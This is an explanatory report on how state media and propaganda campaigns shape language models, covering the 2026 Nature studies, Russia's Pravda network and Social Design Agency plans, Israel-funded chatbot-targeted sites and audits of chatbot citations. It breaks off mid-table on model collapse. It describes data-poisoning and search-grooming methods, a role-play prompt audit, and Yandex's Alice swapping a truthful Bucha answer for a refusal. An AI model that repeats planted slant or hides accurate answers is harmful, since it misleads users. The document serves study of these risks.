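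The main evidence is *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six linked studies published in Nature in May 2026. Its authors include Hannah Waight and Yin Yuan, who had earlier traced the scripted articles in Chinese newspapers, and Margaret Roberts. They use "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. No single study is conclusive, but most fill a gap left by another.

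### State phrasing in a Chinese web corpus

The researchers began with CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 423,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. For documents of equal length with no repeated sequences, this means that they share a fifth of their sequences. One checker judged that 86% of the pairs just above this cut-off involved copying, and another judged that 95% did.

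About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, although the researchers' list of such sites was probably incomplete. Party or government bodies ran several of the sites with the most matches, but others belonged to a biotech company, a machinery maker and a publisher of online fiction. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked every official site would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

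These figures count documents rather than words. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, often because they combine several items or use standard official wording. On the other hand, the two collections cover only part of China's state media. The match rate was higher when the researchers used articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the state television news.

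The paper also says that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, a figure that Princeton SPIA repeats. That ratio compares state text found on any site with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state text, they found it in 0.13% of documents, so a fairer ratio is about 12 to 1.

### What commercial models have memorised

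OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so a count in CulturaX can't show what their models learned from. The researchers looked for signs of state-coordinated media in that data by testing whether the models could complete distinctive phrases. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave five models the first ten words of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

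The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, generally at least as high a share as for ordinary web phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rates for state phrases fell by about half.

Official Chinese prose is full of set phrases, so a model might predict how a phrase continues without having seen the article. To check, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6% of the state ones, so the state phrases were, if anything, harder to predict.

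The researchers also tested three-sentence passages, picked at random from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced the second half of 37 different passages. Some of these are weak evidence, such as Xi Jinping's message of condolence after the 2020 Beirut explosion, because such messages are worded much the same every time. A report on China's interest rate cut of May 2015 is stronger evidence, because three models continued it in nearly the original words and gave the correct new rates, 5.1% for one-year loans and 2.25% for one-year deposits.

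This makes it very likely that the models had trained on some state-coordinated text. But a model can reproduce a government's report on interest rates without describing that government more favorably.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on other Chinese web pages. The two sets of newspaper articles had similar topics, dates and lengths. Every version then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's politics. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a version without the extra Chinese training.

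After the new model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answer was more favourable to the government than the original's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted newspaper articles had a smaller effect, and general web pages had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, as the original had. The version trained on the same number of unscripted news articles answered no but called the system a hybrid, and the version trained on the same number of scripted articles called China a democratic country.

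The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result. Both are Chinese news from a controlled press, so learning more Chinese can't explain the gap. Differences in subject might explain part of it, since the researchers matched articles only by broad topics such as business or local politics.

The experiment's conditions favoured a large effect. One of Nature's referees objected that commercial models also learn from neutral and critical text, while this one trained almost entirely on propaganda. The model also saw the propaganda late in its training, when new text tends to have more influence. The researchers accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The effect also shrank when they did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, which fits the earlier finding that post-training can remove much of a planted preference.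 However, they got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The extra training affected answers most in Chinese and in languages that share some of its tokens, such as Japanese, and less in English. This suggested a way to test commercial models from the outside, by asking them the same question in two languages.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, once in Chinese and once in English. They translated the answers into one language so that the nine research assistants comparing them wouldn't know which was which. When the questions were about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

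The researchers then tested more models on a larger set of questions, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges.

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company had the larger gap, so better models did not make the problem go away.

These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a flat denial that China is an autocracy. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model subject to Chinese regulation, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. Direct control over a model therefore seems to have a more consistent effect than influence through its training data, and one that doesn't depend on the language.

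The pattern also held for questions real people had asked. The researchers used 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party.

Judging by the researchers' sample, only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. Almost half of these requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay. Another 30%, or about one in 200 of all the Chinese conversations, were for information or an opinion. WildChat's users may also be unusual, since they agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. The study shows that the slant can reach real users, but the researchers didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

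### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the gap between languages, the gap should be wider in countries with less press freedom. The researchers tested this in 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. This threshold includes Vietnam, since most Vietnamese speakers live under one government, but excludes Spanish-speaking countries, since people write Spanish in many countries and no single government controls what they publish.

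The researchers put about 134 questions on each country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The lower a country's score, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest media, the national-language answers either differed little from the English ones or were more critical.

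The relationship was similar with most other measures of media freedom. It generally did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so the cause isn't simply that some languages produce more positive answers. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, perhaps because they avoid judging politicians.

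This is still a correlation across 37 countries, only ten of which fall into the index's two worst categories. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan differ from Denmark and Sweden in many ways besides press freedom, including how much text exists in their languages. The study can't separate the effect of press freedom from all of these other differences.

### Other explanations

People may write more kindly about their own country, whatever their government does. That could explain the result for China, but it doesn't explain why the gap was small or reversed in countries with a free press. In Chinese, several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea. Patriotism wouldn't produce that, but Chinese state media might, because it often defends other authoritarian governments.

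Translation could have made some answers sound warmer, but the researchers also translated the answers about other countries, and the raters found no overall gap there. In the 37-country study, the GPT results were nearly the same whether the judge saw the answers in English or in the national language. The Claude results were somewhat weaker in the national language.

AI judges might share the biases of the models they assess. But the human raters found much the same pattern with GPT-3.5, and using human ratings to correct the AI judgements barely changed the estimates. In the 37-country study, replacing Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of the Claude models' answers also made little difference.

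Post-training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Developers probably do more of it in English than in Tajik or Vietnamese, and it may teach models to criticize authoritarian governments mainly in English. The gap would then come partly from harsher English answers. To test this, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese as the comparison language. The pattern across countries largely held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese.

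That makes it unlikely that English answers are the whole cause, but uneven post-training could still widen the gap by letting more of what a model learned in pretraining show in some languages than in others. The slant would then come from state media, and post-training would affect how much of it users see. Developers could check this by comparing their models' answers in each language before and after post-training.

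The researchers' main argument is that each of these alternatives can explain one or two of the results, while state influence on the training data would explain all of them, including the memorised phrases and the stronger effect of scripted news. The argument is good, but it leaves the size of the influence on commercial models unknown.

### Earlier work and newer models

The referee who criticised the Llama experiment also found its main result unsurprising, since models reflect what they learn from, and pointed to three earlier studies. Zhou and Zhang (2024) found that GPT models' answers in English and Chinese were less consistent on Chinese politics than on American politics. Guey and colleagues (2025) found that American models leaned towards the United States and Chinese models towards China, and that changing the language or framing of a question could reverse some models' positions.

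Urman and Makhortykh (2025) compared chatbots' answers about politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. How often the chatbots withheld information or made false claims varied by language. The study was partly about guardrails, the restrictions that companies place on their chatbots, so these differences may not all come from training data.

The referee was right that the gap between languages was already known. The new contribution was to connect that gap to text a government had demonstrably written, and then look for the same pattern in countries with different levels of press freedom.

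The models in the main studies are old. The researchers tested them between November 2023 and early 2025, and none is more recent than GPT-4o. They report replicating the memorisation, two-language and 37-country results with the newest models available at publication. Readers can explore the data on the companion website for *State media control influences large language models*. The replication is reassuring, but the same team did it using the same methods, and developers have released newer models since.

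Companies could also close the gap without removing its cause. For instance, a chatbot might translate every question into English before answering. Chinese and English users would then get similar answers, but any influence of state media on those answers would be harder to detect.

### Influence that nobody planned

The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and the officials behind most of them were trying to influence newspaper readers and can hardly have been thinking of chatbots. The text reached AI models because other sites copied it, crawlers collected it and developers needed large amounts of Chinese text. The researchers believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, also reports this, but tells readers to expect their chatbots to "parrot propaganda". That goes too far, because the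 tests with ordinary questions measured which of two answers was more favourable, not whether the models repeated propaganda.

Censorship adds to the effect of flooding by removing text that would compete with it. In the earlier formula for planted documents, n/(n + g), n can stand for the number of documents that favour the government and g for the number that criticise it. Censorship lowers g, which raises the result. The numbers in this table are invented.

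| | Favourable documents | Critical documents | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Government publishes ten times as much | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| Government removes 90% of criticism | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| Both | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |

Flooding and censorship have the same effect in this example, but developers can do more about flooding. If the extra documents are copies, removing duplicates will undo much of the damage. But filtering can't recover articles that censors deleted before a crawler found them, or supply the ones that journalists were afraid to write.

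Critics abroad can fill some of the gap, which is one reason it matters where a language's speakers live. If nearly all of them live under one government, few people are free to write critically in that language. Funding matters too, because state outlets don't depend on subscribers and often leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers use paywalls. The New York Times and other news organisations have also sued to stop AI companies from using their work without payment.

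The effect of language extends beyond propaganda. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. They then looked at doses for which a country's official schedule differed from the American one. GPT-4o gave the official age an estimated 8% of the time for countries home to 60% of their language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for countries home to 98%. A health ministry therefore has more influence on the answers if few people outside the country speak its language.

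Even so, the models usually gave the wrong age for that country, and more than half the time it was the American age. Text from the United States evidently affects answers in other languages. A government that dominates the text in its own language may have much less influence over a model when the subject is also widely covered in English.

Chatbots also make it harder to tell where a claim came from. In the *Seeing the State* experiments, Chinese readers could often tell scripted articles from ordinary ones. When a chatbot rewords a claim from a scripted article, readers no longer see the official style or the newspaper's name. The researchers worry that this will give governments a reason to start writing text for models to learn from.

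## Are propagandists writing for chatbots, and do chatbots repeat them?

Some propagandists are writing for chatbots. A leaked Russian plan sets monthly targets for "training" AI platforms, and an American contractor working for Israel has confirmed using websites to influence ChatGPT and Claude. Whether this works depends mostly on the subject. Chatbots seldom repeat false claims when people ask plain questions about well-reported events, but they often repeat them when hardly anyone except the propagandists has written about a subject. Chatbots also cite openly state-owned media far more often than the covert sites that have caused most of the alarm.

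### The Pravda network

LLM grooming means publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb it in training or cite it from the web. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of websites unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation. The sites mostly republish pro-Kremlin material in machine translation, with separate sites for different countries, languages and subjects.

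The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,900 a day. The website Pulse-Z reports figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) of about 6,000 a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. The 2024 estimates differ, and the May 2025 figure is a peak, so it isn't clear how fast the network grew.

Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to use and badly translated. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites might be intended for crawlers and language models. That is a reasonable guess, but the sites' design is weak evidence of intent, because a contractor who charges by the article would also produce millions of pages that few people read.

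The network has reached some places that people read. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that most of the network's links on Wikipedia led to crimea-news.com, the network's earliest site. Some links were in Wikipedia editions in minority languages of Russia, including 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar. A link can lead a person or a search engine to treat the site as a respectable source, even though it doesn't put an article's text into Wikipedia.

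### What the Social Design Agency planned

Better evidence of intent came from a 2026 leak of files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for earlier influence campaigns. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen of the files, including chats with officials of the Russian presidential administration, who discuss funding and receive progress reports. A senior official once demanded to know why the agency's head had taken notes at closed meetings, after those notes appeared in an earlier leak.

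One file, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects. Two of them are "self-filling knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia. These are copies of Wikipedia that the agency would edit in Russia's favour. The German one already held more than 200,000 pages and the Armenian one more than 50,000. The blog of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, published an English translation, *Projects 2026*, which gives the same monthly targets for each:

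- edit 100 articles and make 100 graphics for them
- promote the edited articles in search engines 200 times, using "behavioral factors"
- "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles, with a target of 500.

"Behavioral factors" presumably means faked clicks and visits that make a page look popular. "Training" is less clear. An outside firm can't train ChatGPT in the technical sense, and the file doesn't describe the method or what the figure of 500 refers to. Employees might paste the articles into conversations with chatbots, or ask a chatbot questions until it cites them. Pasting them in would probably have little effect on what other users see.

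Unlike the Pravda network, the planned German site would consist almost entirely of ordinary encyclopedia text, which would make the altered pages look trustworthy. At 100 edited articles a month, the agency would alter 1,200 pages a year, or 0.6% of the site. Filters that judge the quality of writing would probably let most of the site's text through. Removing duplicates might not help either. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent version of near-identical documents, and if a German developer did the same, a lightly edited copy might replace the original.

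The leak seems to be genuine. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, checked it for Bloomberg using old internet address records and confirmed that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all at the same address in Russia. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January 2026. One had copied the Russian Wikipedia's page on the Armenian diaspora and removed references to the end of the Soviet Union. The hosting company suspended the sites on 9 June, two days after Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, decisively won an election despite Russian efforts against him.

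The agency was also building a fake research institute and aimed to publish 50 rewritten think tank reports a month on each of four sites. Its site summarised a paper presented at a French institute and added a conclusion not found in the paper, that Europe faced an economic and political crisis.

These files are strong evidence of what the agency wanted to do, and fairly good evidence that it had started. They contain much less about results, and the agency's own figures are unreliable because its funding depends on them. For example, it counted 86 million views for an invented story about Ukraine's president buying apartments in Dubai, and 10 million of those came from posts by 19 people working for the project.

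Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack enough editors to keep them up to date. That is a good reason to doubt that people will use them, but it matters less if the aim is to get a chatbot to cite a few hundred edited pages. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, thought the risk was greater in smaller languages, where AI companies may have few staff who can recognise a manipulative source.

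### What Israel paid for

Israel has also paid for websites apparently written for chatbots. More is known about this campaign because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who work for foreign governments to register and file copies of their contracts and materials.

In August 2026, news outlets reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which presented itself as an American research organisation. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month, and describes them as written by AI. According to a notice at the bottom of one of the institute's articles, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), the American company Piro distributes the article on behalf of Havas, an advertising group acting for the Israeli government's advertising agency.

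The article's format would suit a chatbot that searches the web. Ten of its 16 headings are questions someone might type, and a short answer usually follows immediately. The article states seven times that one model refused 56% of ordinary prompts about Jewish people. Chatbots often copy only a few passages from a page, so repeating a figure makes it more likely to be copied. But people in a hurry also like this format, so it doesn't prove that the article was meant for machines.

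The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) for Piro comes with a $900,000 work order for a "digital storytelling pilot". The work order allots $400,000 to the costs of making videos and doesn't mention AI. An advertisement by Piro's Daniel Rosenberg, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, is better evidence that the firm tries to influence chatbots. In it, he offers to help brands influence the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's work for Israel was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record.

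Unlike an invented story about a president's apartments, the article on racial bias cites academic papers and explains some of their limitations. A government can influence chatbots with accurate material by choosing which subjects to cover and publishing a great deal about them. The institute was less open about its funding. According to the Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), the institute added a statement admitting that an earlier version of the page had denied any external funding, but insisting that the denial "was true when it was written".

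A second contractor, Clock Tower X, has been more direct. It belongs to Brad Parscale, who used to run Donald Trump's election campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the company's contract covers results in GPT conversations, and that Parscale confirmed using websites to influence search engines and chatbots. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed fees of $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in total. The filing describes this only as "digital advertising" for a campaign against antisemitism, so it doesn't show how much of the money went on influencing AI.

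Tests of whether chatbots cite propaganda have had mixed results so far. A company working with Parscale built nine websites and tested them on a simulated AI platform, but ChatGPT cited none of them when Axios journalists tried it (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the Hanover Institute's articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to the Israeli technology site CTech. But Midlane (2026), in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use the institute as a source.

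These were small tests, and chatbots' answers vary. The publicity may also have changed the results, since Midlane's article appeared a week after the first reports. By then, searches on the institute's topics might have returned news stories about it, or the AI companies might have blocked the institute. CTech points out that citations like these come from web searches, so they don't show that anyone has changed the models themselves.

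### Six audits

To test this more systematically, researchers have asked chatbots large sets of questions about known propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the first widely reported audit in March 2025. It found that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Articles such as Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* quickly spread the figure.

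A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test and found only 5% of answers supported false claims. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Four more audits followed. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for ISD, counted how often chatbots cited Russian state sources when asked about the war in Ukraine. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026), by fact-checkers in Armenia, tested chatbots on seven stories from campaigns before the country's June election. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) looked only at subjects that mainstream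 news had barely covered. The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined what chatbots cited during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

| Audit | Questions | Languages | Chatbots | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | English | Ten | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
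| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | English | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | 416 | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 on the war in Ukraine | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok | 300 | 18% cited Russian state sources |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | 21 on seven stories about Armenia | Armenian, English, Russian | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | 504 | Propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions |
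| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | English in its examples | Claude, Mistral | 128 each | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | English, Latvian, Russian | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | 18,263 | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

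Some of these audits cover fewer questions than their number of answers suggests. Alyukov and colleagues put each of their 13 prompts to the chatbots 32 times. Repeating the prompts gives a good idea of how consistent the answers are, but 13 prompts can't represent everything people ask about Russia.

### Why the results range from 5% to 71%

Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. Three were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from the other ten prompts, which were about narrow or obscure claims. GDI chose only obscure claims, so its figure of about 70% measures how chatbots perform on some of the hardest questions for them.

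A single question can also distort an average. In the Armenian audit, 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions were about whether world-famous artists had criticised Pashinyan. The chatbots got 11 of their 24 answers on that story wrong (46%), but only one of 144 on the other six stories combined. The overall error rate of 7.2% is therefore a poor estimate for that story or for the others.

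The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. Maristany de las Casas asked chatbots three kinds of question, 100 of each. The chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11 answers to neutral questions, 18 to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24 to requests for material supporting such a view. One of these requests was written as if from a journalist who wanted examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street for the army.

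When Hovhannisyan and colleagues told chatbots to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write up a false story, 53.3% of the answers were propaganda. This tests whether a chatbot will follow a bad instruction. The prompt already contains the story, so the chatbot could write the article even if nobody had ever published propaganda. The result is relevant to the cost of making propaganda, but it is not evidence of LLM grooming.

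Questions with a false premise produced propaganda only 4.2% of the time, less often than neutral questions did. Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that an openly false premise makes the model more cautious. That is plausible, but the difference is about five answers, and nearly all the errors on neutral questions were about the artists.

The audits also count different things. A chatbot can repeat a claim to debunk it, cite a propaganda site while giving a correct answer, or give a false answer without citing any propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, only four of which used the links to support a false claim. In all, 21 answers supported false claims, so most of those did not rely on a Pravda link.

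GDI's figures look less extreme on this basis. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Many of the rest attributed the claim to its source or warned that nobody had confirmed it. As a share of all 128 answers, those that presented a claim as true made up about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

Reports about the audits don't always distinguish these measures. An article by Riddle Russia describes ISD's 18% as the share of answers with traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources. ISD counted only the sources, so an accurate answer that cited the Russian foreign ministry for the ministry's own position would have counted toward the 18%.

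Some chatbots repeat propaganda more often than others. In the Armenian audit, Gemini produced propaganda in 36% of its answers, compared with 14.6% for Claude, which also refused to answer more often than the others. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 75 questions about Russian propaganda. Claude models ranked highest, while Mistral's were in the bottom third. However, a Claude model scored the answers, with disinformation experts checking its judgement.

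### Asking in Russian

ISD found that language had little effect. Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found a much larger effect. Sources from Russia and other hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian and 4.0% of answers in Latvian. These results don't conflict, because ISD did not test Russian.

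The gap probably exists because a question in Russian leads chatbots to search for Russian pages, many of which come from the Russian state's large media outlets. The researchers think Latvia's Russian-speaking minority and Russian-language media made the effect larger. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how chatbots search in Russian, wherever the election is.

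The chatbots' answers in Latvia were generally factual, so citing a state source did not necessarily mean repeating a false claim. But the chatbots rarely mentioned that a source was state-owned. A voter who would distrust an article on a Russian state news agency's website might accept the same information in a chatbot's summary.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found no increase in these citations before the election. They take this as a sign that ordinary search behaviour caused the citations, not a coordinated campaign. The inference is reasonable, but the finding rules out only a campaign timed for the election, because a flood that had run at the same rate for years would also produce no increase.

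Differences between languages can also come from training or from deliberate restrictions. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* describes tests of Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. In one case it generated a truthful answer about the Russian massacre in Bucha, but replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. Flooding would not explain that replacement, because the model had evidently learned the truth. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's terms in 29% of its Russian answers, a difference that could come from its training data.

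### Memory or search?

Most of the audits tested chatbots with web search available, as ordinary people use them, so they can't reliably show whether a false claim came from a search result or from the model's training.

The clearest cases suggest that chatbots find propaganda through web search. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude had plainly looked this up, because it quoted a Russian defence ministry statement reported on 19 July 2026 and said it could find only Russian state media repeating it. When asked the same question repeatedly, Mistral sometimes found no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated as fact that Russia controlled the village.

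Chatbots don't always link to the pages they use. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers for signs of other sources. Counting links alone would have missed some of the influence of Russian state media.

The audits are weaker evidence about training. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test in April 2025, before most of the Pravda pages counted in Common Crawl had appeared there. Their low figure is good evidence that the network had little influence on chatbots at that time, but we can infer very little from it about models trained later. The best evidence that state media affects what models learn comes from the Nature studies, which mainly concern articles written for newspaper readers.

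### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the few Pravda citations they found to data voids. A data void is a subject on which little reliable material exists, so unreliable pages dominate the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines in 2019, and it applies equally to chatbots that use search engines. On this account, chatbots cite Pravda sites because they find nothing better, whatever the sites' owners intended.

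The evidence for this is fairly good. The citations appeared only with narrow prompts, and different chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts, so random invention is an unlikely cause. The Pravda network also translates almost everything its sources publish. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if it were trying to exploit data voids, it would concentrate on subjects that other media ignore.

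That last argument is less convincing, because the network doesn't need to know where the voids are. Machine translation costs so little that the network can publish on everything, and a few pages will cover subjects with no competing pages. The pattern in the citations is also inconclusive, because a successful attempt to groom search results would also show up first on obscure subjects, where it is easiest to rank highly.

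Supporters of the grooming explanation can point to the Social Design Agency's plans, which strongly suggest that Russian operators are interested in chatbots. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), written for Lawfare, NewsGuard analyst Sadeghi argues that Russia, China and Iran all seed falsehoods where reliable information is missing. Pravda sites still turn up occasionally in other tests. In a German study of 675 queries to five AI systems, summarised by EU DisinfoLab, Claude cited them several times.

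The two explanations are compatible, because a data void is a condition that helps a propagandist's grooming succeed. A propagandist can also create the void by inventing an event. When the Russian defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye, independent reporters had written nothing about it because it had not happened. The number of genuine reports, g in the formula n/(n + g), was 0, so a handful of articles could fill the search results. The same number of articles about Bucha would have to compete with thousands of genuine reports.

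A void of this kind may last only until journalists investigate the story, but chatbots can repeat false claims before then. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia and probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's claims. This didn't require a flood of content, because few other sources had covered the new story yet.

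Debunking a story doesn't always stop chatbots from giving false answers about it. The question about Pashinyan and famous artists came from fake videos of two rock singers, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, that circulated in March 2026. CivilNet exposed the videos, yet months later chatbots still told its fact-checkers that international stars had criticised Pashinyan. These answers may not have come from the videos, however. In the ones CivilNet quotes, Claude and Gemini named other artists, such as the singer Serj Tankian, and the fact-checkers could find no such statements by them. The models may have been guessing at a plausible answer, as they sometimes do when they have little information.

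The Latvian audit fits neither explanation well. Covert Pravda sites made up only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest were to official bodies and openly state-owned media. These citations were most common on well-documented subjects, where there was no void to exploit. ISD found Russian state sources in 53 of 300 answers, but only two links to Pravda sites. The Russian state's greatest advantage seems to be that it has run large, easily found news outlets for years.

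### Blocking the sources

If chatbots repeat propaganda because they find it through search, blocking known propaganda sites should help. GDI tested this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and comparing 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 to one.

The answers barely changed. Ten of the 34 agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that could be chance. GDI acknowledges that the sample was too small to show a difference. It has compiled such lists for advertisers, so it had some interest in a better result, but it calls them only a partial solution.

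One possible reason is that the same claims can appear on sites that aren't on the list. For example, ISD found that when ChatGPT was asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited the same English article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster banned in the EU. ChatGPT had found a copy on an Azerbaijani website, and it listed this alongside verified sources.

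## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote?

Models that learn from other models' text tend to lose whatever is rare in it. If each model learns only from the output of the one before, the text gets steadily worse. Average quality declines much less when developers keep the original data in the training set, and many developers now add machine-written text on purpose. Rare material is still at risk, which matters because flooding works by making unwelcome information rare. A flood's slant could also persist after its sponsors stop, if models pick it up and people publish what the models write. There is evidence for the separate steps of this loop, but nobody has traced a political slant through the whole loop.

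### How a rare account disappears

Suppose that 99% of the documents about a factory fire give the government's account and 1% give the workers' account. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, and the next model learns only from those.

Each new document has a 99% chance of giving the government's account, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model's training data won't include the workers' account, so neither that model nor any later one can reproduce it. If some documents do give the workers' account, it could still disappear in the next round. The chance that it is gone after two rounds is 53%.

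Larger samples slow this down:

| Documents per round | Chance of losing the workers' account in the first round | Average rounds until only one account is left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | about 11 |
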